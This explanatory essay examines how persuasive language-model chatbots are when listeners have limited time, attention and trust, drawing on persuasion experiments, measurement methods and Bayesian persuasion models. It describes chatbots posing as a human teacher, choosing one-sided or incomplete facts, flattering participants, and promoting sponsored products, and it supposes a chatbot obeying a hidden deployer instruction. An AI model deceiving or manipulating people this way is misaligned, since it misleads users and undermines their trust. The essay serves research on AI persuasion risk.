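# How persuasive language models are when listeners have limited time, attention and trust

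## What a persuader needs from a listener

Researchers mostly use short text conversations to study how well AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT or Claude, can change what people think or do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that current models are more persuasive in these conversations than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Researchers pay people to take part in such experiments. Outside them, a persuader first has to get the listener to stop, read and believe.

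A conversation from December 2024 shows what a persuader needs from a listener. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had people on the paid survey site Prolific chat with a version of Claude about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that US state colleges charge state residents. The chatbot introduced itself as an AI and asked for the participant's view. The participant opposed the policy, saying it would strain resources meant for residents who had contributed. The chatbot called this a fair point and added that many of these students grew up locally and that their families often pay local taxes. The participant objected again, saying that these students are not legal residents and that people who followed the rules should come first. The chatbot praised that respect for the rules,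 then asked whether the participant would like to hear why many of these students have no path to legal status. The participant said yes. The chatbot wrote that they need an employer to sponsor them for specialized skills, and that they cannot get those skills without going to college.

That argument arrived only in the chatbot's fourth message, so the participant had to stay long enough to reach it. They also had to read closely, which they evidently did, since they answered each point. And they had to take the chatbot's word on immigration law, because it offered no source. (The account is incomplete. US law lets close relatives sponsor immigrants too.)

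The researchers supplied the chatbot's argument, and the model chose when and how to use it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) explains that a large language model is a program that learns patterns in how people use language, often from hundreds of billions of words. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, for instance by rewarding it for answers that people like. They could also reward it for answers that change minds. A prompt is the text that a model receives before it writes, and it can include instructions that the listener never sees. In their long prompt, Chen and colleagues asked for simple language and replies of at most 60 words, told the model to name the listener's emotions, and listed three common objections with a rebuttal to each, including the point about employer sponsorship.

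### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful, deliberate attempt to influence someone's mental state through communication, while that person keeps some freedom. The freedom requirement excludes coercion, such as forcing someone to sign a petition at gunpoint, whatever the signer thinks of the cause.

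Researchers disagree about whether persuasion requires intent. The psychologists Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, count any change in attitude that results from exposure to a communication, and do not mention intent. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, require it. Their definition is hard to apply to language models, because philosophers and computer scientists still argue over whether a model can intend anything. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by defining persuasion by how it works, as an appeal to a person's thinking or decision-making that the person could in principle resist.

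Jones and Bergen divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which uses open argument and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Manipulation includes deception, which works by giving the listener a false belief. Other authors reserve the word "persuasion" for the rational kind. Research on AI mostly uses the broad sense because a model instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix the two.

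The tuition experiment shows how hard this line can be to draw. For some participants, Chen and colleagues had the model pose as Nicole, a 34-year-old teacher from El Paso. By Jones and Bergen's definition that is deception, even if every argument about tuition was sound. The version that identified itself as an AI is harder to classify. It gave reasons that a listener could check, but it also chose facts that favored one side, paid compliments and followed a script for building rapport. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that there may be no clear line for the selective use of facts. Druckman points out that researchers readily study storytelling as a way to reduce prejudice, even though stories can stray far from the facts, because they approve of the result.

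### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller built his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* around a two-step model, in which people must receive a message (encounter it and take it in) before they can accept or reject it. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), he credits the two-step idea to earlier research and judges that the core of his model still holds up.

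A course handout, *John Zaller's RAS Model*, describes his rules for when people receive a message and when they resist it. The more engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. They resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. The people a persuader can reach most easily on a topic will therefore often be the best equipped to reject the message.

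Since a message has to get through both steps, its total effect is a product:

total effect = share of people who attend × effect among those who attend

Suppose 1% of a city of a million people attend to a message, and it changes the minds of 10% of them. That is 10,000 readers and 1,000 changed minds, or 0.1% of the population. A much weaker message that changes the minds of only 2% of those who attend to it would change 10,000 minds, ten times as many, if half the city attended to it.

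If 1% of people listen and 10% of those are persuaded, there is also far more room to gain listeners than to improve the argument. A perfect argument could raise the total at most tenfold, while getting everyone to listen could raise it a hundredfold. Real media seem to follow this pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues note that pieces of digital content differ much more in how many people see them than in how strongly they persuade each viewer.

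The effect used in the formula has to come from people who would choose to attend to the message. Most experiments measure it under forced exposure, where researchers pay or require people to take in the message, so the averages include people who would never have clicked on it. Those who would choose to attend might be more curious and so easier to persuade, or they might already agree, leaving no room to persuade them further. Chen and colleagues complain that almost all earlier work on language models measured acceptance but not reception.

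A listener can accept a message and report a new opinion in a survey, yet act as before. Zaller concedes that his model mostly explains what people tell pollsters. He cites work by Gabriel Lenz, which found that voters adopt their party leaders' positions on major issues but then give those positions little weight in their political choices.

### Weighing arguments or following cues

Zaller's steps don't explain how a listener decides whether to accept a message. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model is the best-known attempt to explain this. They use "elaboration" to mean how carefully a person thinks about information relevant to an issue. It depends on motivation, such as whether the issue matters to the person, and ability, such as whether they know enough and can concentrate. They give the example of a tax plan from the US Treasury Secretary. One citizen goes to the library,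 consults tax attorneys and reworks their own tax return under the new rules. Another supports the plan because they trust the Secretary, or rejects it because it raises taxes.

Petty and Cacioppo describe two routes to persuasion. On the central route, listeners think about the arguments, and the quality of those arguments decides the outcome. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues, which are features of the situation that can sway people without any thought about the arguments, such as the speaker's standing or the number of arguments. Nobody has time to examine every message they receive in a day, and most people most of the time fall somewhere between the two extremes.

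Experiments from the early 1980s support the distinction. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the quality of a message's arguments, the expertise of its source and the personal relevance of the issue. Participants' attitudes depended mainly on argument quality when the issue affected them, and mainly on the source's expertise when it did not. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements. Featuring famous athletes instead of ordinary citizens made more difference to readers who had little involvement with the product.

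Quantity is the cue that matters most for chatbots, because language models can produce long cases very easily. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe an experiment in which people who seemed to be using simple rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. They may have learned from experience that strong cases tend to be long.

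Finding that more arguments persuade more people is consistent with both routes. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to buy the brand. If the reasons concern health, smokers over fifty might read and weigh them, while teenage non-smokers might just notice that there are twenty. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, but their data could not show why. Each claim might have added something, a longer list might have been more likely to include the one argument a listener cared about, or listeners might have taken the length itself as a sign of a strong case.

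Under the model, change that comes from weighing arguments should last longer, resist later attack better and predict behavior better than change that comes from cues, so these differences can help tell the two apart. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again months later and did not find that the AI's effects had faded at the faster rate expected from shallow processing. This counts somewhat against the idea that listeners were merely impressed by volume, but cannot rule it out.

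One weakness of the theory is that researchers usually identify "strong" arguments by asking people which ones seem strong, as Druckman points out. This makes the claim that strong arguments persuade nearly circular. O'Keefe also found that such ratings are no better than a coin flip at predicting which message will actually persuade people. Another weakness is that people who make little effort don't always rely on cues. In a study Druckman cites, they followed their party on environmental policy but responded to the arguments on health care, a topic they had presumably heard more about.

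### Objections and credibility

Counterarguing, which comes up throughout this research, means producing objections, silently or aloud, while taking in a message. The participant in the tuition chat objected aloud twice, so the chatbot could answer the objections, which a television advertisement can't do.

Researchers disagree about how often people counterargue. Petty and Cacioppo's work gives strong evidence that engaged people can, and Zaller accepts this but doubts that they do it much in politics. He points out that the best-informed voters, who should be the best at objecting, agree most consistently with their own party across issues as unrelated as abortion and taxes. He admits that this pattern could also arise if informed people reason independently from similar values. The format also matters. Druckman describes research in which people who watched a segment from the other party's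 favored news channel argued against it in their heads and moved further from its position. When they also discussed the topic with a group that included supporters of the other party, they moved somewhat towards that position. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to persuade by conversation, though the people in those groups talked face to face.

Source credibility is the listener's judgment of whether the speaker knows the subject and is honest about it. Petty and Cacioppo found that a speaker's expertise helped persuasion in some studies, made no difference in others and occasionally backfired. The message can also affect credibility. Speakers who appear to argue against their own interests become more credible, while open advocates may become less so because people often dislike those who visibly campaign for change.

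### Time, attention and trust

**Time** covers how long the exchange lasts and how fast the text arrives. In the tuition experiment, the chatbot wrote 258 words in the median conversation. The models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested averaged 294 words in a single reply and began delivering it in under a second, while the elite debaters they competed against averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. A model can therefore fit far more argument into the same quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this may also leave the listener less opportunity to counterargue. But a listener who is short of time can leave if a long reply doesn't seem worth reading.

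**Attention** covers whether people engage at all and how closely they read. Chen and colleagues also tried recruiting through advertisements from Meta, the owner of Facebook, offering a $1 gift card to anyone who chatted with the bot. In 59% of those conversations, the person typed nothing. Paid experiments mostly remove this problem by design. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, excluded participants who failed an engagement check. This is sensible for comparing persuaders, but we learn little from it about people who would fail such a check in ordinary life.

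**Trust** means whether listeners believe what they read, and it does not necessarily depend on accuracy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). The partner was a stranger, and listeners did not know whether it was a person or a machine.

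In Zaller's terms, attention mostly decides whether a listener receives a message and trust whether they accept it, while time affects both. Multiplying the probabilities of reception and acceptance ignores how these factors interact. If Petty and Cacioppo are right, a distracted listener with two minutes to spare relies on cues instead of weighing the arguments, so who is speaking starts to matter more than what they say. A model that persuades people in fourteen-minute conversations by presenting a lot of evidence may therefore be much less persuasive in a two-minute one.

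## How experiments measure persuasive success

Researchers measure how far a conversation changes people's minds by randomly assigning some people to a persuader and others to a comparison group, then comparing the two groups' answers. They need the comparison group because they can't observe what someone would have thought without the conversation.

### A standard experiment, step by step

In the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, listeners first answered three questions about a UK policy, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the three answers because any single answer is noisy. Software then randomly assigned each listener either to a persuader or to an active control, a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The conversation ran for two to ten turns, and listeners could end it after the second. Then they answered the same three questions again.

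The change from the first answer to the second is not enough by itself. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happened in between. This happens in both groups, so comparing them removes it. A regression does the comparison, and in its simplest form it looks like this:

after = a + b × before + e × T + error

In the equation after = a + b × before + e × T + error, "before" and "after" are a listener's two answers. T is 1 for listeners assigned to the persuader and 0 for the control group, who have a neutral chat, so e is the persuasive effect. The numbers a and b describe how first answers relate to second ones when nobody is trying to persuade. The error is everything else that affected the listener's second answer, such as a misread question. With invented values of a = 5, b = 0.9 and e = 14, the equation predicts that a listener who started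 at 40 would answer 41 after the neutral chat and 55 after the persuasive one.

Random assignment makes the estimated effect correct on average, even without adjusting for the answers people gave before the chat. But people's views on a topic like immigration differ far more than one chat will change them, and this variation can hide a small effect. Adjusting for the earlier answers removes most of the variation. If answers before and after the chat correlate at 0.9, a study that adjusts needs only about a fifth as many people as one that doesn't for the same precision.

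The full equation in Hackenburg and colleagues' paper also adjusts for the issue, the listener's number of previous conversations, and the individual persuader and listener. Adjusting for individuals matters because 6,923 people produced 18,978 conversations across the four studies. Treating each conversation as if it involved different people would make the results look more certain than they are.

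### Scale points and shares of people

In a hypothetical experiment, two persuaders each talk to an identical group of ten listeners, and a control group's opinions do not change. Anyone who scores above 50 counts as agreeing.

| Listener | Before | After persuader A | After persuader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 40 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| 5 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
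| 6 | 40 | 60 | 55 |
| 7 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 8 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| 9 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| 10 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| **Average** | 43 | 57 | 47 |
| **Number who agree** | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Persuader A moved the average attitude by 14 scale points, and persuader B moved it by 4. But A raised the share of people who agree from 40% to 50%, while B raised it from 40% to 60%. A is therefore better at shifting attitudes, although B is better at winning a vote. The same data can also be reported as the share of opponents converted, which is one in six for A and one in three for B.

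An average effect of 14 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by 14 points, or that 14% of people went from 0 to 100 and nobody else moved. A conversion rate of 14% measures how many people crossed the midpoint, but not how far they moved. If they all went from 49 to 51 and nobody else moved, the average would rise by about a quarter of a point. There is no fixed formula for converting one measure into the other, because the relationship depends on how many listeners start near the midpoint. A study that reports an effect of 14 scale points therefore can't be ranked above or below one that reports a conversion rate of 10%.

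How researchers score answers can affect whether they find a difference. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with campaign advertisements on a five-point scale. The advertisements moved the average answer slightly further, by 0.059 points, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance alone (p = 0.018). When the researchers counted only whether people supported the policy, the chatbot and the advertisements had almost the same effect (p = 0.896).

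Some studies also label their units misleadingly. Hackenburg and colleagues report movement on their 0 to 100 scale in "percentage points", which sounds like a change in the share of people who hold a view. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, recode a five-point answer as support or no support, then report an effect of "0.203 scale points". This sounds like movement along a scale, but it means that the share of people expressing support rose by 20.3 percentage points.

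Measuring persuasion in scale points captures small movements, but some of those may not matter. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues' study of AI conversations about elections, questioned whether a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded anything meaningful, and asked for a separate analysis of people who crossed 50. The share of people who cross 50 is closer to what decides an election, but it does not count a listener who moves from 5 to 45.

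A study that includes many people who already support the position being argued will tend to find a smaller average effect, because someone who already answers 100 can't move up. In their second experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le had the chatbot argue against whatever each participant already believed, which left everyone room to move. This is reasonable, but the result isn't comparable with one from a study in which everyone hears the same side.

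### Choosing the comparison

The measured size of a persuasive effect depends on the comparison group. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment in which 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored product when ordinary search results displayed it prominently. The share was 26.8% when a chatbot only listed sponsored products first, and 61.2% when the chatbot actively promoted them. The promoting chatbot raised the share by 39 percentage points over search, but that difference combines the effect of chatting with the effect of the sales pitch. Comparing the two chatbots isolates the pitch, which accounts for 34 of the 39 points.

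In political experiments, the simplest control group sees no message. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) used this design to test 172 campaign messages in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. This design measures a message's total effect, including any effect of just thinking about the issue for a minute. A neutral chat is a stricter control because both groups spend time typing to a partner who answers. But the control group discusses a different topic, so this design can't show whether, or how much, a balanced discussion of the same policy would also have moved people.

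In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding control group, which read static information cards that also favored one side. The difference between the groups therefore shows how much more persuasive the chatbot is than one-sided reading material. If the cards persuade people too, this difference will be smaller than it would be with a control group that read nothing.

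Comparing a model with a campaign advertisement or a human persuader shows whether the model beats what campaigns can already use, but not why, because a chatbot and a video differ in length, format and content. Chen and colleagues used a three-minute video in their first experiment, then switched to advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds because real campaigns rarely get three minutes. They also kept a control group that watched an unrelated video, so they could tell whether both treatments worked or neither did.

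Researchers can skip the advertisement group and use one of many results from earlier research. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analyzed 146 experiments that US campaigns ran on 617 advertisements, with over 500,000 respondents. But participants and settings differ between studies, and this can matter a lot. Chen, Kalla and Le had to use an earlier result when a technical fault replaced their minimum wage advertisement with a blank page. In their group's earlier study, the advertisement had shifted 9.7% of people against raising the wage. After they reweighted that result to match their new participants, it fell to 5.9%, even though both studies had recruited from the same survey site and used a nearly identical setup.

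### Ratings of persuasiveness

A much cheaper method is to show people a text and ask how persuasive it seems. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes how the company did this for its o1 model. OpenAI took posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to change it. It collected persuasive replies that people had written and had its models write their own. Human evaluators graded the replies from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,000 evaluations.

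OpenAI reported that its models were in roughly the top 80 to 90% "percentile" of humans, meaning that a randomly chosen model reply had about an 80 to 90% chance of getting a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply. The grades measured impressions, and nobody measured whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Another test also measured impressions, by asking people which of two political messages they found more persuasive. OpenAI's o1 won 47.1% of the time against its GPT-4o model.

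Chen and colleagues criticized OpenAI for rating o1 a "medium" persuasion risk mainly on evidence of this kind. O'Keefe's finding that ratings don't reliably predict effectiveness comes from 151 pairs of messages. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of them, which is within the range of chance.

Expertise doesn't seem to help people predict which messages will persuade. Broockman and colleagues asked 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict the effects of 172 messages. Both groups did barely better than chance, and highly experienced professionals did no better than the rest. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) notes that 91% of the professionals were directly involved in developing messages. Predicting how others will react differs somewhat from rating a text, but if people who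 write campaign messages for a living can't predict which ones will persuade, hired evaluators probably can't either.

In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message's effectiveness and their attitudes. They concluded that such ratings are useful for developing campaigns. O'Keefe responds that this correlation compares people, while a campaign needs to compare messages.

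Suppose three readers rate message A at 50, 60 and 70, and it moves them by 4, 6 and 8 points. Three others rate message B at 48, 58 and 68, and it moves them by 6, 8 and 10. Across all six readers, ratings and movement correlate strongly, at 0.78. Yet message A has the higher average rating (60 against 58), and message B has the larger average effect (8 points against 6). Readers who are impressed by a message may well be the ones it moves, but we can't tell from this which message to send. O'Keefe's argument therefore seems right when the goal is to rank messages or models, as OpenAI's was.

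OpenAI has since dropped this kind of test from its main safety process. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the risks the company tracks before releasing a model, and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would no longer specifically evaluate persuasive capabilities.

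Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine randomized experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either talked to a model for at least five exchanges or read cards. Afterward they rated the belief again and made choices with real consequences, including one involving money. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) used results from this work to judge whether the model was safe to release.

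Akbulut and colleagues counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, and the count did not consistently predict how much people changed. This is also a reason not to rely on reading transcripts to measure persuasion.

### What can go wrong

Some participants may report a change of mind to please the researcher, since most can guess what the study is about after ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for a policy. Comparing two persuaders helps with this problem, because both make the study's aim equally obvious. Comparing a persuader with a neutral chat doesn't solve it, because the neutral chat gives participants no such aim to guess.

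Another check is to ask participants again much later. Hackenburg and colleagues did so 5 to 10 months after the conversation and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 scale points but was still detectable. They argue that mere politeness would not last that long, and the result is good evidence that the effect was not all politeness. But we can't tell how much of the original 12.9 points was politeness, because the measured effect would shrink whether participants stopped giving polite answers or a real change in their attitudes faded. Measuring actions that require participants to give something up also helps, although Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that effects on actions need not match effects on attitudes.

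Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but unequal dropout can make them differ by the end. If a pushy persuader annoys people into quitting before the last question, only the more receptive ones remain, and the persuader seems more persuasive than it was. A referee of the election study by Lin and colleagues raised this concern and asked at what point people had left the conversations.

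In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, between 3.5% and 5.0% of listeners left without giving a final answer. In the first two studies, fewer people left the AI and control groups than the human persuaders' groups. The researchers used Lee bounds to estimate how much this difference could affect the comparison. If 97 of 100 people finish with the AI and 95 of 100 with a human, the AI group has two extra finishers, but nobody knows which two. Removing the two with the highest final scores gives the lowest plausible estimate of the AI's advantage, and removing the two with the lowest scores gives the highest. The method assumes that the AI never caused anyone to leave who would have stayed with a human. The lowest estimate still favored the AI.

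**Inattentive participants.** Some people on survey sites click through without reading, which adds noise and makes every persuader look weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4 for the engagement check that removed such people. They also disabled copying and pasting to keep participants from submitting chatbot text. An engagement check is safest before the conversation starts. If the check comes later, a dull persuader might cause people to fail it, and excluding them would bias the comparison in the same way as dropout.

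Participants in these studies are volunteers who joined a survey site and chose to take part. Another referee of the election study pointed out that someone willing to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than a typical voter. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the AI's advantage over humans held across 49 demographic, political and other subgroups, and it was significant in 45 of them. This suggests that the advantage holds for many kinds of volunteers, but it can't show how people who don't volunteer would respond. Results can also vary by country, and Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between the three they studied.

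### What paying people to listen leaves out

Hackenburg and colleagues paid listeners about £12 an hour, so a typical fourteen-minute conversation cost around £2.80 in wages. They estimated the average effect of being assigned to a persuader, among people who joined the site, accepted the pay, passed the engagement check and answered the final questions. This estimate can be used in the previous section's formula as a proxy for the effect among those who attend, but the share who attend remains unknown.

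Screening participants widens the gap between experiments and real campaigns. A real campaign would count someone who skims the first message and types "ok" as a failure, but a study with an engagement check may remove that person from the data.

A study that pays people to stay may rank persuaders wrongly if they would lose different listeners outside the laboratory. The models' much longer replies could drive away more unpaid readers than a human's short ones, and the study would not detect this.

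## What theory predicts when attention is costly and trust is partial

The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a persuader can gain a lot by choosing which information to produce, even when the listener is fully rational and knows that the persuader has an agenda. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. The paper's basic model assumes that the listener can take in information without effort and that the persuader reports every result honestly. Neither assumption is safe outside paid experiments, and dropping each one changes the predictions differently.

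### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent and is assumed to convict.) Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without evidence the judge acquits everyone.

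The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows how the investigation works, and the prosecutor must by law report its full outcome. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases, while a well-chosen biased one would lead to convictions in 60%.

Suppose the report says "guilty" of every guilty defendant and also of a share b of the innocent ones. After a "guilty" report, the judge's belief is

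chance of guilt = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × b)

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7 × b is no more than 0.3, so the prosecutor can raise b to 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the report then names all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the people it names are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60. She does this knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

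The prosecutor can't do better than 60% because a rational listener's belief after reading a report must, on average, equal her prior, the belief she held before reading it. If the judge expected the report to make her more suspicious on average, she should already be more suspicious. In this example, her belief that the defendant is guilty ends up at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, which averages 0.3, her prior. If she convicted a share q of defendants and her belief was at least 0.5 each time, her average belief would be at least 0.5 × q. That average can't exceed 0.3, so q can't exceed 0.6.

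The conviction rate has gone from 0 to 60%, but the judge's average belief hasn't moved. Hackenburg and colleagues found that real conversations do move average attitudes, though this doesn't prove that listeners are irrational. The rule that the average stays fixed concerns what listeners themselves expect. Their average can shift because the case is better than they expected, or because they forget to discount for a partner who gives only one side, and measuring attitudes on a scale doesn't show which of these happened.

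### When listening takes effort

With the report that works best for the prosecutor, the judge correctly convicts 30 defendants out of 100 and correctly acquits 40. She would also be right 70% of the time if she ignored the report and acquitted everyone. Reading the report therefore gains her nothing, so she won't read it if doing so takes any effort.

Let c be the cost of reading, on the scale where a correct verdict is worth 1. The judge decides whether to read after learning how the investigation works. She is wrong only about the innocent people whom the report names, so a reader is right with probability 1 − 0.7 × b. Reading is worthwhile if

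1 − 0.7 × b ≥ 0.7 + c

which means that 0.7 × b can be at most 0.3 − c. The conviction rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × b, so the most the prosecutor can get is 0.6 − c. At a cost of 0.1, for example, the report may name only 20 innocent people instead of 30, and the judge convicts 50 people out of 100. At 0.3 the report has to be perfect. Above 0.3 even a perfect report isn't worth reading, and the conviction rate drops from 30% to zero.

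The persuader therefore has to be more informative when attention takes effort. The extra accuracy benefits innocent defendants, but it leaves the judge no better off because it only offsets her effort.

People's willingness to listen depends on the time and effort required relative to the stakes. A patient choosing a treatment may happily read for an hour. But a voter's opinion on college tuition for other people's children will almost never change the policy, so the voter gains little personally from being right and may not find the question worth ten minutes of reading. Paying people to listen removes this obstacle, but in the model it also removes the pressure on the persuader to say something worth hearing. An argument that works on paid listeners may therefore not hold the attention of an unpaid audience.

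Listeners also differ in how burdensome they find listening. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) models a persuader who can't see these differences. Each listener first chooses how much effort to put into listening, which sets the chance that the message gets through, and then chooses what to do. These two choices resemble Zaller's two steps. People with a strong leaning gain least from listening, because the message is unlikely to change what they do. An audience that isn't paid to listen should therefore contain many undecided people. The paper also finds, for a common type of message, that a small burden of listening leads to more information than no burden.

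The judge example shows that a persuader's best report depends on who is in the audience. Suppose reading a report takes no effort for half the judges and an effort of 0.2 for the other half. With a report aimed at the first group, the prosecutor convicts 60% of defendants in their courts and none in the others, or 30% overall. A more honest report that both groups will read leads to convictions of 40% of defendants everywhere, so the prosecutor prefers it. But if reading takes no effort for nine judges in ten, the first report leads to convictions of 54% overall, and the prosecutor chooses it even though the remaining judges won't read it.

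A chatbot can give each person a different message, and in Dall'Ara's model this helps a persuader who knows things about listeners that they wouldn't volunteer. Dall'Ara proves that a single well-designed message can achieve anything that a menu of messages can when listeners pick from the menu themselves. In the example, every judge would pick the more honest report. But if the prosecutor could observe how much effort it takes each judge to attend to a report, using a separate report for each group would raise the conviction rate from 40% to 50% when the groups are equal in size.

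### Partial attention and complicated questions

The judge either reads the whole report or ignores it, while real listeners skim. *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) lets the listener choose how closely to read, with more effort needed to take in more information. Listeners sometimes misread the message, and how often depends on how much is at stake for them. When the question has two possible answers and the persuader cares only about the listener's action, as the prosecutor does, the persuader gives more information than when attention takes no effort, as in the simple example. The later version, *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2021), adds that a bare recommendation no longer works, because the listener would sometimes ignore it.

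More information doesn't always help the listener. Bloedel and Segal find that when there are many possible answers, a persuader whose interests conflict with the listener's may add detail to distract them. In Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, for example, an online retailer seeking revenue can gain from detailed product information that makes shoppers more likely to buy low-quality goods by mistake.

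Even a persuader who wants only the best for the listener may withhold information. *Attention Management*, by Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, proves that giving full information is guaranteed to be best only when the problem has a single issue, such as guilty or innocent. With several issues, the listener might spend effort on the wrong one. *Optimal Attention Management*, by the same three economists, describes a teacher preparing a student for an exam on which each answer is "true", "false" or "uncertain". The teacher cares only about the score, while the student also wants to limit effort. To raise the student's expected score, the teacher should present some clearly true or false items as uncertain if attention takes fairly little effort, and stress only one side of some uncertain items if it takes more.

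In Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei's model, the listener spends effort learning about the world, which suits someone working through a pile of data. In Bloedel and Segal's model, the listener spends effort working out what the persuader said, which seems closer to reading a chatbot's replies.

Bloedel and Segal find that if a listener has a fixed amount of attention, a persuader who shares the listener's goals should always disclose everything, and the listener will pick out what is useful. Simplifying helps only when the listener decides how much attention to give. Someone paid to sit through a 15-minute study comes closer to the first situation, while someone scrolling on a phone is in the second. The style that works best in an experiment, even for an honest adviser, may therefore be too dense for ordinary use.

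### When the listener can't be sure the rules hold

Suppose reading again takes the judge no effort, but the prosecutor follows the announced procedure only with probability x. Otherwise, the prosecutor can send any report and always sends "guilty". The judge can't tell whether the report she received followed the procedure. For a chatbot, x could stand for the chance that it follows its developer's published rules rather than a hidden instruction from whoever deployed it.

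An innocent defendant now gets a "guilty" report with probability x × b + (1 − x). The judge still convicts if this is no more than 3/7, so the prosecutor sets

b = (x − 4/7) / x

When x is 0.8, b is 2/7. The official procedure names fewer innocent people to make up for the invented reports, and the judge still convicts 60% of defendants. When x is 4/7, or about 57%, the official procedure must be perfectly accurate to maintain that rate. Below 4/7, no procedure can make up for the invented reports. If x is 0.5, for example, even a perfect procedure leaves 35 of every 100 defendants innocent but reported "guilty", alongside the 30 who are guilty. A defendant with a "guilty" report is then only 46% likely to be guilty, so the judge acquits everyone. The conviction rate therefore stays at 60% until x falls below 4/7, then drops to zero.

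Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, prove for a general version of this model that such a collapse is possible at some level of trust and some prior whenever there is a truth the persuader would rather hide. They also find that lower trust can help the listener. In their example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and orders a report from the central bank, which might give in to political pressure. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm can invest 0, 1 or 2. If the firm is certain the bank will resist pressure, the leader orders a vague report. Investment averages 1.5, and the firm earns no more than it would have without a report. If the firm sees only a two-thirds chance that the bank will resist, the leader has to order a fully revealing report. Average investment falls to 1.33, but the firm's expected profit rises from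 1/4 to 1/3. With any less trust, the report has no effect and the firm invests 1.

The judge never gains from lower trust in this way. She can only convict or acquit, and the prosecutor has no moderately bad news to hide, since any report that leads her to acquit already shows that the defendant is innocent.

A judge with a higher attention cost also needs more trust before she will read a report. If a share 1 − x of reports is invented, those reports wrongly name at least 0.7 × (1 − x) of all defendants. A judge with attention cost c tolerates wrong judgments on at most 0.3 − c of defendants, so she reads only if x is at least (0.4 + c) / 0.7.

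| Attention cost | Highest conviction rate | Wrongful convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30 | 70% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 20 | 80% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 10 | 90% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
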